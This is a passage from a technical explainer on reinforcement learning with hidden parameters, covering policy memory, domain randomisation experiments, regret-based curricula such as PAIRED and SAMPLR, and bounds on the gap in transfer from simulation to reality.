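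The impossibility result applies only to linear rules. Without disturbances, a nonlinear memoryless rule can stabilise both systems. One such rule divides the possible sizes of $x$ into bands, each 2.2 times as wide as the one below, such as 1 to 2.2 and 2.2 to 4.84, with the pattern continuing in both directions. The controller acts as if $a = 1.1$ in the band from 1 to 2.2, as if $a = -1.1$ in the next, and so on, alternating across all the bands. A correct guess brings $x$ to zero at once. A wrong guess multiplies its size by 2.2, which moves it into the next band, where the controller makes the opposite guess. The controller therefore doesn't need to remember its last guess, because the current size of $x$ determines the next one. However, a disturbance near the edge of a band can make it repeat a wrong guess.

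Conversely, memory does not always make a linear rule sufficient. Fujinami and colleagues give a second example, $x_{t+1} = x_t + b\,u_t$ plus a disturbance, where $b$ is either 1.1 or −1.1 and its sign is unknown. No linear rule stabilises both cases, however much memory it has. A nonlinear policy can act once, observe which way $x$ moves and then choose the right direction. As in the Probe problem, it has to act to learn which case it is in, because the two systems behave identically when $u_t = 0$.

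### Whether training finds the best rule

A good rule may exist without the learning algorithm finding it. Fujinami and colleagues study this for *policy gradient*, which repeatedly changes a policy's coefficients a little in the direction that improves the average result. Their policies are linear rules over the last $H$ states, and the cost adds up the squares of the state and the action. They prove that policy gradient reaches the lowest average cost possible for a given $H$ over a sample of systems, under two conditions:

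- Any two systems in the training distribution must be similar. The difference between their dynamics must stay below a threshold that can be calculated in advance.
- The initial rule must already stabilise every sampled system, at no more than 8 times the lowest possible average cost.

The theorem gives a guarantee about optimisation over similar systems, but it does not explain why memory helps with dissimilar ones. Its similarity condition becomes stricter as $H$ grows, whereas the two-system example suggests that an agent with a longer memory can handle systems that differ more. Fujinami and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not fully capture this, and they leave open whether the condition is necessary.

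The paper also cites a result that the memory length needed to stabilise three or more systems is undecidable in general, so its algorithm finds the length by trial. The algorithm starts with a memory length of $H = 1$ and heavily discounted costs, which stay finite even if a rule fails to stabilise the systems. It then gradually removes the discounting, adding a step of memory if progress stalls. In a test on 10 simulated versions of an inverted pendulum, with masses and lengths between 0.5 and 5.0, the cost began to fall substantially only at $H = 5$.

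### Pushing a puck and turning a block

Two experiments at OpenAI compared policies with and without memory on real robots. The earlier one, *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017), trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. It randomised 95 parameters, including the puck's friction and the mass of each part of the arm, which ranged from a quarter to four times its default value. The critic received these parameters and had its own memory, while the policy had to infer them.

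They compared an LSTM with two *feedforward* networks, which carry no information from step to step. One received only the current state, and the other also received the previous eight states and actions.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Trials on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Feedforward with history | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Feedforward | 83% | 67% | 12 |
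| Feedforward, no randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The benefit of randomisation is clear even with so few trials, since the feedforward policy never succeeded without it. The evidence for memory is weaker. The LSTM succeeded in 25 of 28 trials and the memoryless policy in 8 of 12. If the two were equally good, the LSTM would still lead by at least this much about one time in ten by chance. The LSTM also did better in simulation, with four training runs per architecture, but by a smaller margin.

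Peng and colleagues also trained LSTM policies with some simulation parameters fixed. Success on the robot fell to 29% (17 trials) when the time between actions was fixed during training, and to 25% (12 trials) when training included no sensor noise. Fixing the masses of the arm's parts reduced success less, to 64% (22 trials). The policies' memory therefore did not make up for important variation missing from training.

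In the second experiment, reported in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one target orientation after another. They counted consecutive successes until the hand dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on a target or reached 50 successes. Over ten trials each, the median was 13 for an LSTM policy, 3.5 for a feedforward policy whose critic had memory, and 3 when neither the policy nor the critic had memory.

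The size of this difference is uncertain because the LSTM's results ranged from 1 to 50, and Andrychowicz and colleagues tested each policy at a different time. The hand often broke, and repairs often changed how it behaved.

The simulations give better evidence of how memory helped. The LSTM policy had an advantage over the feedforward policy only when the physics varied between episodes, as we would expect if it was inferring hidden parameters. Without randomisation, the two learned equally fast and reached the same performance. Neither policy observed the block's velocity or the hand's joint angles, so if the LSTM had helped simply by recovering these from earlier observations, we would expect it to have had an advantage without randomisation too.

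Andrychowicz and colleagues also tested whether the LSTM's internal state contained information about a hidden parameter, the block's size. After five seconds of simulated handling, they could correctly predict from that state whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases, although sizes varied by at most 5% either way. This shows that the network stored information about the block's size, but not that it used the information to choose its actions.

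Because it had to learn to handle all the variation, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience with full randomisation to reach the performance it reached in about 3 years without randomisation.

### A separate module for adaptation

In these LSTM policies, a single network has to learn both to infer the conditions and to act on them. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) splits the task in two for a four-legged robot, using a variant of the teacher-student method.

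1. In the first phase, a walking policy trains in simulation with access to the hidden parameters. An encoder network compresses 17 numbers, including friction, payload and the strength of each motor, into 8 numbers $z_t$, and the policy receives these along with the robot's current state and previous action. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together.
2. In the second phase, an *adaptation module* learns to estimate $z_t$ from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. The simulator knows the correct $z_t$, so this is ordinary supervised learning.

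On the real robot, the module's estimate replaces the encoder's output. The estimate updates 10 times per second, while the walking policy acts 100 times per second.

In the second phase, Kumar and colleagues have the robot walk using the module's own estimates of $z_t$, which start out random, and train the module to predict the correct values from the resulting history. This way, the module trains on the stumbles that its errors cause. If the robot walked with the correct $z_t$ instead, the module would train only on smooth walking.

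The simulation tests used parameter ranges slightly wider than those in training. The hidden parameters also changed about once per second on average, which made the problem harder than a latent MDP, where they stay fixed for the episode. The results are averages over three training runs with 1,000 episodes each.

| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Receives the correct $z_t$ | 76.2% |
| Estimates $z_t$ from history (RMA) | 73.5% |
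| Trained with randomisation but without $z_t$ | 62.4% |
| Estimates the 17 original numbers from history | 56.5% |

Half a second of history thus recovered about 80% of the difference between the policy without $z_t$ and the policy given its correct value. Kumar and colleagues describe the policy without $z_t$ as very conservative. Like the fixed rule in the two-system example, it must act acceptably under all conditions.

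Estimating the original parameters worked worse than using no estimate. Different parameters can have nearly the same effect on the robot's movements, so it may be impossible to tell from the history which of them has changed. This ambiguity does no harm if the same response is right in either case. The eight numbers only have to contain what matters for walking, just as the agent in the tiger puzzle only has to keep a running count.

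As in other teacher-student methods, training gives the walking policy no incentive to act just to gain information. This does little harm in walking, because every step shows how far the joints' movements differ from the commanded ones.

The real robot performed well in many settings. It crossed an oily sheet with plastic-covered feet in 90% of attempts and carried up to 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate. It did much worse with the adaptation module switched off. But the walking policy had trained with a correct $z_t$, so this comparison shows that the policy depends on the estimate, not that adaptation beats a policy designed to work without one. Kumar and colleagues tested that kind of policy only in simulation, to avoid damaging the robot.

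### How much history recent robots use

*VIRAL* (2025) later varied the amount of history directly. It trains humanoid robots to move around and handle objects from camera images, also with a teacher and a student. Students that received past observations consistently outperformed one that saw only the current step, and longer windows improved performance further. This held for both an LSTM and a feedforward network with history.

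*Learning Robust Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation from Joint Sensors with Proprioceptive Transformer* (2026) reports a test in which a real robot hand rotates a 55 mm cube and a transformer has to infer the cube's state from the hand's own signals. A 10-step history gave better results on every measure than a 1-step or 3-step history. With joint sensors, though, rotation slowed from 8.33 revolutions per minute with one step of history to 8.17 with three. Each setting had only three one-minute trials, so the ranking is tentative.

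## When does the mix of simulated conditions change the policy?

The training distribution acts as a *prior*, the probability that the agent gives to each condition at the start of an episode, before it has any evidence. The mix matters whenever later evidence doesn't show clearly which condition the agent is in.

Suppose a self-driving car chooses its speed on each stretch of road. With invented numbers, driving fast earns a reward of 1 on a dry stretch and −3 on an icy one, while driving slowly earns 0.2 on either. If a share $q$ of stretches is icy and the car cannot tell which, driving fast earns $1 - 4q$ on average. Driving fast is therefore better than driving slowly only if less than 20% of stretches are icy.

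An agent that trains with 50% ice learns to drive slowly, which earns 0.2 per decision. If only 2% of real roads are icy, driving fast would earn 0.92, so the agent loses 0.72 per decision. An agent that trains with 2% ice learns to drive fast. On roads with 50% ice, it earns −1 instead of 0.2, so it loses 1.2 per decision.

The car now has a sensor that is right 90% of the time. The table shows the probability each agent assigns to ice after a reading, and the action it takes.

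| Reading | Trained with 50% ice | Trained with 2% ice |
|---|---|---|
| "Dry" | 10%, drives fast | 0.2%, drives fast |
| "Ice" | 90%, drives slowly | 15.5%, drives fast |

The agents now disagree only after an "ice" reading. On roads with 2% ice, the cautious agent's loss falls from 0.72 to about 0.02 per decision, because "ice" readings are rare there. On roads with 50% ice, the other agent's loss rises from 1.2 to 1.4. That agent still always drives fast and earns −1, while an agent that uses the sensor earns 0.4.

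With a perfect sensor, both agents drive fast on dry roads and slowly on ice. The mix no longer changes the policy, as long as both conditions occurred in training.

### The general rule

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) state the general result in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*. If training and deployment cover the same conditions, changing how often each one occurs can alter the optimal action only where the history does not determine the hidden parameter.

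To derive this, let $\xi$ be the hidden parameter, $h$ the history so far and $\bar p$ the deployment distribution. The value of a policy $\pi$ after history $h$ is an average over the possible values of $\xi$, weighted by the agent's belief. Bayes' rule turns that belief into a product of prior and evidence:

$$\bar V(\pi\mid h) = \sum_\xi \bar p(\xi\mid h)\,V(\pi\mid h,\xi) = \frac{\sum_\xi \bar p(\xi)\,P(h\mid\xi)\,V(\pi\mid h,\xi)}{\sum_\xi \bar p(\xi)\,P(h\mid\xi)}$$

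Here $P(h\mid\xi)$ is the probability of the observations in $h$ under $\xi$, given the agent's actions. The frequencies of the conditions enter only through $\bar p(\xi)$. Replacing $\bar p$ with the training distribution $p$ gives the value that training maximises.

If only one value $\xi^*$ could have produced the history, $P(h\mid\xi)$ is zero for all others. The factor $\bar p(\xi^*)P(h\mid\xi^*)$ then cancels, leaving $V(\pi\mid h,\xi^*)$, which is the same under both distributions. But if $\xi^*$ never occurred in training, the fraction for the training distribution becomes 0/0, and the result cannot be used to predict what the agent will do.

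An undecided history does not guarantee that the mix changes the action. Driving slowly is better once the odds of ice exceed 1 to 4, and each reading from the 90% sensor multiplies or divides those odds by 9. Every agent that trains with between 2.7% and 69.2% ice therefore learns to drive fast after "dry" and slowly after "ice". This range depends on the sensor:

| Sensor accuracy | Shares of ice in training that lead to this rule |
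|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | None |
| 70% | 9.7% to 36.8% |
| 90% | 2.7% to 69.2% |
| 99% | 0.3% to 96.1% |
| 100% | Any share between 0% and 100%, if both conditions occur |

So with better evidence, a developer doesn't need to know the real frequencies as precisely. A longer history has a similar effect. After two independent "ice" readings, even the agent that trained with 2% ice assigns ice a 62% probability and slows down. A memoryless learner can't combine readings, and the training frequencies enter directly into the averages of its auxiliary MDP.

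Jiang and colleagues note that even a long history may not be enough to tell which conditions the agent is in, because the environment is inherently random or because, as in the Probe problem, finding out reduces the agent's reward.

### Rare conditions and imperfect training

The general rule applies to optimal policies, but real training stops before reaching one. Suppose the car has a perfect sensor and trains with 2% ice. The best policy earns 0.984 per decision, and always driving fast earns 0.92. If training stops once the policy is within 0.1 of the optimum, the agent may never learn to slow down. On roads with 50% ice, it would then earn 1.6 less per decision than the best policy, even though its sensor detects the ice.

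*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. Its example is a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. A mouse that always heads for the corner does nearly as well in training as one that looks for the cheese.

They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and accept any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If mazes that distinguish the two goals make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of training, a policy that sends the mouse to the corner can be accepted. The theorem shows only that training can produce such a policy, but in their grid-world experiments, domain randomisation did produce one when the distinguishing mazes were rare.

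Developers therefore have a reason to make rare conditions more common in training than in reality, even when the agent can observe them.

### Curricula that choose the conditions

A *curriculum* changes the training distribution as the agent improves. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the example of a legged robot whose training starts on level ground and later adds uneven terrain and pushes. It advises developers to keep some of the earlier cases and to check that the final training distribution still covers the deployment conditions. But coverage alone is not enough for the car without a sensor, because both of its training mixes cover both roads.

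In *unsupervised environment design*, an algorithm chooses the simulated conditions to suit the current policy. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term. The developer supplies a simulator with free parameters, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and the algorithm picks their values. Each setting of the parameters is called a *level*.

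An adversary trained to find hard levels by minimising the agent's return tends to build impossible ones, such as mazes with an unreachable goal, from which the agent learns nothing. Dennis and colleagues instead reward the adversary for the agent's *regret*, which is the best possible return on a level minus the agent's return. Regret is zero on an impossible level, because no policy could do better than the agent.

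The best possible return is usually unknown, so their method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent:

1. The adversary proposes a level.
2. Two agents, the *protagonist* and the *antagonist*, each play several episodes on it.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the adversary and the antagonist to raise this number and the protagonist to lower it.

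If agents earn more reward for finishing sooner, the adversary earns the most from the easiest level that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not. Levels therefore get harder as the protagonist improves.

Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonist on mazes designed by people, with ten trials for each of five training runs. It solved 40% of trials in one difficult maze and 18% in another. An agent trained with domain randomisation never solved either maze, probably because randomly placed blocks rarely form long corridors.

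*Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) selects levels instead of designing them. The simulator generates random levels, and the algorithm scores each by how much the agent could still learn from it. It then replays levels with probability

$$P_{\text{replay}} = (1-\rho)\,P_S + \rho\,P_C$$

where $P_S$ favours levels with high scores and $P_C$ favours levels that the agent has not played for a long time, since their scores may be out of date. The number $\rho$ sets the balance.

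*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) replaces the original score with an estimate of regret and stops training the agent on new random levels, which serve only to find candidates for replay. The agent learns from less data, but the random levels no longer move its policy away from the one with the lowest worst-case regret.

Regret is still hard to estimate. The 2021 paper approximates it using errors in the agent's value estimates, or the gap between those estimates and the best return so far on the level. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and proposes a new one. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) does not use regret, and instead chooses levels that the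 agent sometimes solves but has not mastered.

### What minimax regret promises

PAIRED and the 2021 replay method are designed to produce a *minimax regret* policy, one whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. Both provably produce one if training reaches a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training may not converge.

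In the driving example without a sensor, driving slowly on a dry road has a regret of 0.8, and driving fast on ice has a regret of 3.2. If the car drives fast with probability $f$, its regret is $0.8(1-f)$ on dry roads and $3.2f$ on ice. The worst-case regret is lowest when the two are equal, at $f = 0.2$, where both are 0.64.

The adversary's equilibrium mix contains 20% ice. With more ice, the agent would always drive slowly, and the adversary would gain by switching to dry roads. With less, the agent would always drive fast, and the adversary would gain by switching to ice. The mix depends only on the payoffs, not on the weather where the car will operate.

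The resulting driver is too cautious wherever ice is rare. With 2% ice, it still drives slowly four times out of five and earns 0.34 per decision instead of 0.92. In return, the gap between its earnings and those of a driver who can see the road is guaranteed to be exactly 0.64, however common ice is.

The guarantee is much stronger if the agent observes the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in that case, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret optimum is within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return under every deployment distribution. If the conditions are hidden, the bound also includes the regret that no single policy can avoid, which is 0.64 here. In their experiments, regret-based curricula produced fewer corner-seeking mice than domain randomisation but did not eliminate them.

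Unavoidable regret can also stall training. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe two T-shaped mazes that look identical but have the goal on opposite sides. Reaching the goal earns 1 and failing earns −1, so an agent that guesses has a regret of 1 on both. Ordinary mazes in the same problem have a regret of at most 0.9. A regret-maximising adversary therefore keeps choosing the T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and neglects the ordinary mazes, where it could still improve.

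Their remedy holds the agent's behaviour fixed for every history that can arise on the highest-regret levels, minimises the worst regret on the remaining levels, and then repeats both steps. This restores learning on the ordinary mazes, but the resulting policy still uses the adversary's mix as its prior, so the remedy would not make the driver less cautious.

*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) reports that a policy can also collapse into overly conservative driving when an unconstrained adversary in simulated traffic deprives it of a useful learning signal. Restoring the real frequencies of hidden conditions would not by itself solve that problem.

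### Correcting the curriculum's bias

Jiang and colleagues (2022) call the mismatch between a curriculum's mix and the real one *curriculum-induced covariate shift*. The simplest correction, which they call *naive grounding*, lets the curriculum control everything except the hidden parameters that the agent can't infer from its history. The curriculum might choose the shape of a road, for example, while the simulator samples ice at its real frequency. The agent then learns the right prior but gets little practice on ice.

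Their method, SAMPLR (Sample-Matched Prioritized Level Replay), lets the curriculum choose icy roads and corrects what the agent learns from them:

1. The replay method picks a level with high estimated regret, and the agent starts to drive on it.
2. At each step, the algorithm computes a belief about the hidden parameters from the agent's history, with the real frequencies as the prior.
3. It draws new hidden parameters from this belief and copies the car's current physical state into a second simulator that uses them.
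4. The second simulator computes the reward and the next state that follow from the agent's action.
5. The agent learns from this *fictitious transition* instead of the one on the replayed level.

Suppose 50% of roads in the curriculum are icy, compared with only 2% of real roads. After an "ice" reading, the second simulator makes the road icy in 15.5% of cases, the same rate as in reality. Driving fast then gives an average reward of 0.38, and the agent correctly learns to drive fast. The curriculum has raised the share of decisions that follow an "ice" reading from 11.6% to 50% without changing which action is best after that reading.

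Jiang and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, the policy is close to optimal on the histories that arise on each level, including rare levels. Ordinary training guarantees this only on average. If a policy is within 0.01 of the optimum on average, it could still fall short by as much as 0.5 on a level with a probability of 2%.

### Fruit and black ice

Jiang and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks, with ten training runs per method. In one, the agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct, and the agent cannot tell which. The apple is correct with probability 0.7. A correct apple earns 3 and a correct banana earns 10. Always choosing the banana is best because its expected return is 3.0, compared with 2.1 for the apple.

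Domain randomisation uses the right frequencies but doesn't help agents learn the long route, and its agents' return reached only about 1.0. The uncorrected curriculum did worst. It kept switching which fruit was correct to raise the agent's regret, so the agent never settled on one. Agents trained with naive grounding crossed more rooms and learned to choose the banana. SAMPLR is equivalent to naive grounding in this task because the hidden parameter affects only the final reward.

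The other task is a racing game where invisible black ice covers some pieces of track. On ice, the car can neither accelerate nor brake. For each training track, the simulator draws the probability of ice from a distribution with an average of 1/16, or about 6%. SAMPLR updates this distribution as the car drives. After ten pieces of track, four of them icy, the expected share of ice ahead rises to 19%.

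The agents then drove on unfamiliar Formula 1 tracks. The table gives average returns with standard errors.

| Ice on the test track | Domain randomisation | Uncorrected curriculum | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic mix | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
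| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding on the realistic mix and beat it when there was more ice, as we would expect if the extra practice helped without making the agent over-cautious. Jiang and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for its advantage at 40% and 60% ice. The evidence that it beats domain randomisation looks weaker from the standard errors in the table, which give p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.04 if we treat each training run as one observation.

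The uncorrected curriculum did worst in every row, and it gave the agent less ice than domain randomisation did. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it favoured ice-free tracks because they allow higher returns and therefore larger regrets. The experiment confirms that a curriculum can distort the mix, but the work was motivated by the opposite distortion, in which too much ice makes a driver over-cautious. A developer therefore cannot assume that a regret-based curriculum will over-sample the dangerous condition.

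### When the real frequencies are uncertain

To use SAMPLR, the developer must be able to reset the simulator to any given state, which is usually possible, and must know the real frequencies of the hidden conditions, which is harder. The racing experiment met both requirements, with an exact belief and an exact copy of the simulator, but training still took 42 hours instead of 24. Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating unknown frequencies from data, but warn that a biased estimate will bias the policy.

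Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, bound the cost of a wrong prior for *Thompson sampling*. This algorithm draws one possible condition from its belief at each step and takes the best action for it. Over $H$ decisions under the same hidden condition, a wrong prior costs at most

$$2H^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV} \cdot B$$

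Here TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors assign to any event, and $B$ is the largest possible difference in average reward between two actions. If the real share of ice is 2% and the estimate is 5%, TV is 0.03. In the driving example $B$ is 3.2, so the bound is about 0.19 for one decision and 19 for ten. No policy can lose more than 32 over ten decisions, so a bound of 19 gives little information.

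Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the factor $H^2$ is unavoidable for the worst priors. Over a very long horizon, though, evidence should correct any prior that gives the true condition some probability. A wrong prior matters most when the agent has little time to learn, as when a news site can make only a few recommendations before a new visitor leaves.

*Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) studies agents that learn the prior from a series of related tasks. Its method widens the learned prior to allow for errors in the estimate. A comparable precaution for the car would be to train with somewhat more ice than the records show. For example, with the 90% sensor, raising the share of ice in training from 2% to 3% is enough to make the agent slow down after an "ice" reading. On roads with 2% ice, this lowers the average reward by only 0.02 per decision.

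### Curricula that change what the evidence means

A curriculum can mislead the agent even when the hidden conditions keep their real frequencies. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) shows this with a version of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the agent pushes a box to a goal. At each step, a hidden variable makes the box yellow with probability 1/4 and blue otherwise. Pushing the box into the goal earns 10 when the box is yellow and −10 when it is blue, so the agent should wait for yellow.

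Suppose a curriculum simplifies the task by painting the box yellow at every step. The hidden variable still determines the reward, so a push now earns 10 with probability 1/4 and −10 with probability 3/4, an average of −5. The agent learns never to push a yellow box. Li and colleagues found that agents trained with four existing curriculum methods, including Prioritized Level Replay, failed to learn the task when the methods could fix the colour.

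In the earlier formula, this curriculum changes the evidence term $P(h\mid\xi)$ but not the prior $p(\xi)$. Yellow used to reveal the hidden variable but now gives no information about it. Naive grounding would not help because the hidden variable's values already occur at their real frequencies.

Li and colleagues give a test for which variables a curriculum may safely change. The developer draws a diagram of which variables influence which, and adds a marker for the proposed change. The change is safe if, once we know the agent's observation and action, the marker gives no information about later rewards. The starting positions of the agent and the box pass the test, but the colour of the box fails. The developer can apply the test using the diagram alone, without knowing the probabilities, but has to know that the hidden variable exists.

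## What can be proved about transfer from simulation to reality?

The *sim-to-real gap* is the usual measure of how much return is lost by training a policy only in simulation. It equals the best achievable return in the real environment minus the trained policy's return there. If the best possible controller would achieve a return of 90 on a real robot and the trained policy gets 70, the gap is 20.

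Chen and colleagues, whose latent MDP describes domain randomisation, prove bounds on this gap for policies that never train on real data. They assume the following:

- The simulator is a set of $M$ MDPs that share states, actions and rewards but differ in their transition probabilities.
- One of these MDPs is exactly the real environment, but the developer doesn't know which.
- An episode lasts $H$ steps, and no policy can lose more than 1 per step.
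- Training draws each simulator with equal probability and finds the policy with the highest average return, which may use the whole history.

The bounds also depend on $D$, an upper limit on the diameter of every simulator in the set. A simulator's *diameter* is the largest expected number of steps between any two states, using the fastest policy for each pair. On a five-by-five grid where every move succeeds, the diameter is 8, the distance between opposite corners. If $D$ is small, the agent can recover from a wrong turn quickly.

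### How the gap grows with the length of the task

The table gives the main results, leaving out constant factors. $S$ is the number of states.

| Set of simulators | Gap | Effect of making $H$ four times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded diameter, distinguishable simulators | At most $D M^3 \log(MH)\log^2(SMH/\delta)/\delta^4$ | Slight increase |
| Bounded diameter, any $M$ simulators | At most $D\sqrt{M^3 H\log(MH)}$ | Bound roughly doubles |
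| Bounded diameter, hardest sets | At least $\sqrt{DMH}$ | Bound doubles |
| Unbounded diameter, hardest sets | Proportional to $H$ | Gap quadruples |

Simulators are distinguishable if every two of them have some state and action for which the absolute differences between their next-state probabilities add up to at least $\delta$. For example, if a long step succeeds with probability 0.9 on a dry floor and 0.2 on ice, the probabilities of success and failure each differ by 0.7, for a total of 1.4. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) later removed $H$ from the squared logarithm in the first row's bound, so that bound grows only in proportion to $\log(MH)$.

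In the second row, the gap grows more slowly than the episode length, so the loss per step tends to zero as episodes get longer. An agent with memory makes most of its mistakes while it still has little evidence about which simulator it is in. The third row shows that every policy has a gap of order $\sqrt{H}$ on at least one set. The upper and lower bounds agree in their dependence on $H$, apart from logarithmic factors, but differ by a factor of $M\sqrt{D}$.

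These results describe rates of growth and are of little use for predicting the gap for a particular robot. With $M = 10$, $D = 10$ and a constant factor of 1, the bound in the second row is smaller than the largest possible loss, $H$, only if the episode lasts more than about 1.7 million steps, which is nearly five hours at 100 decisions per second.

The last row comes from an example that works like a corridor with ten identical doors that lock behind the robot. One door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other nine lead to rooms with no reward. The good door is different in each of ten simulators. The robot has no evidence about which door is good before it chooses, so it guesses and loses about $0.9H$ in reward on average. The diameter is infinite because the robot can never return to the corridor.

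Chen and colleagues defend the assumption of a bounded diameter by pointing out that a robot arm can move between any two positions in constant time. But many failures are hard to reverse, and the theory doesn't cover tasks in which a single mistake can end the attempt. In OpenAI's block-turning experiment, for instance, a trial ended when the hand dropped the block.

### Why a good average limits the loss in each simulator

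Chen and colleagues prove the upper bounds by comparing the average-optimal policy with a simpler one. Their key lemma states that if some policy loses at most $C$ in every simulator, the average-optimal policy loses at most $MC$ in any of them.

To prove this, let $g_i$ be the average-optimal policy's loss in simulator $i$, and let $g_*$ be its loss in the real environment. Then

$$\frac{g_*}{M} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i \;\le\; C$$

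The left inequality holds because no loss is negative, so the loss in the real environment cannot exceed the sum of all the losses. The right inequality holds because the comparison policy's average loss is at most $C$, and the average-optimal policy has at least as high an average return. With ten simulators and $C = 5$, the losses add up to at most 50, but all 50 could occur in the simulator that matches reality.

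The same argument works if training draws the simulators with unequal probabilities. If the real environment has probability $p$ in training, the loss there is at most $C/p$. For a robot that trains on nine dry floors for every icy one, the bound is about $1.1C$ on dry floors and $10C$ on ice. If training stops at a policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, the bound weakens to $(C+\varepsilon)/p$.

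It remains to find a comparison policy with a small $C$. For distinguishable simulators, it works by elimination:

1. The agent picks two of the remaining simulators and finds the state and action where their predictions differ most.
2. It travels to that state. It doesn't know which simulator's route is right, so it tries the fastest route of each one in turn, for $2D$ steps. The right route gets it there in that time with probability at least 1/2.
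3. It takes the action, records the next state and repeats this until it has enough observations. It then discards the simulator that makes these observations less likely.
4. When only one simulator is left, the agent follows that simulator's optimal policy.

There are $M-1$ rounds of elimination, and each observation takes about $MD$ steps of travel, so the loss grows as $DM^2$ times the number of observations per round. The third factor of $M$ comes from the lemma. The number of observations grows as $1/\delta^4$, which is 6.25 million for two floors whose success probabilities differ by 0.01. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be looser in $M$ and $\delta$ than necessary.

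If some simulators are too alike to tell apart, the comparison policy acts as if it were in the remaining simulator with the highest achievable long-run reward. It discards that simulator only when the observations differ from the simulator's predictions by more than chance would explain. Until then, the policy collects roughly the reward the simulator predicts, which is at least as much as any policy could collect in reality, so it loses little even if it has the wrong simulator. Its total loss is of order $D\sqrt{MH\log(MH)}$, and multiplying this by $M$ gives the second row of the table.

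The factor $M$ is not just an artefact of the proof, as another of Chen and colleagues' examples shows. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. The first always earns 0.5. The second earns between 0 and 0.25 in every simulator except one, where it earns 1. Suppose there are 405 simulators and episodes last 100 steps. An agent that tries the second action once, and continues with it only if it earns 1, loses less than 0.5 in any simulator. But trying it loses more than 0.25 in each of 404 simulators, more than 101 in total, and gains at most 50 in the exceptional one. The average-optimal policy therefore never tries the second action. If the exceptional simulator is the real one, the policy loses 50 out of a possible 100.

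### Continuous parameters

Most simulators draw friction, masses and delays from continuous ranges. The set is then infinite, and the probability of drawing the real values exactly is zero. Chen and colleagues replace it with $\nu(\varepsilon)$, the probability that training draws a simulator within a distance $\varepsilon$ of reality. The lemma becomes

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{C}{\nu(\varepsilon)} + L\varepsilon$$

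where $L$ limits how quickly the trained policy's return changes as we move from the real environment to nearby simulators. For infinite sets, $C$ again grows roughly as $\sqrt{H}$, with a measure of the set's complexity in place of $M$.

Suppose the simulator draws five parameters independently and uniformly, and a draw counts as close if each parameter falls in the correct tenth of its range. The probability of a close draw is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. Even if the comparison policy has a loss of only 1 in every simulator, the bound is at least 100,000. Accepting the correct fifth of each range raises the probability to 1 in 3,125 but doubles the distance $\varepsilon$. If the developer doubles all five ranges to be more confident that they include the real values, the probability of a close draw falls by a factor of 32.

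Peng and colleagues' puck-pushing robot performed far better than this bound suggests. For its 95 randomised parameters, the same calculation gives a probability of $10^{-95}$, yet the LSTM policy succeeded in most trials on the real robot. One reason may be that many of these parameters hardly affected the task. The theorem allows the developer to choose a measure of distance that ignores such parameters, but each parameter that matters still divides the probability by ten.

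Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) make a similar criticism in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*. They argue that the theorem depends on a constant probability of drawing a simulator very close to reality, a condition rarely met in continuous problems. Three of them also co-wrote the earlier paper.

### Fitting the simulators to real data

A developer who has recordings from the real machine can use them to make close draws more likely. In *offline domain randomisation*, the developer first fits a distribution over simulator parameters to the recordings and then trains on simulators drawn from it. Fickinger and colleagues analyse a version that fits a normal distribution $\phi$, with a mean and a spread, by maximising the likelihood of $N$ recorded transitions:

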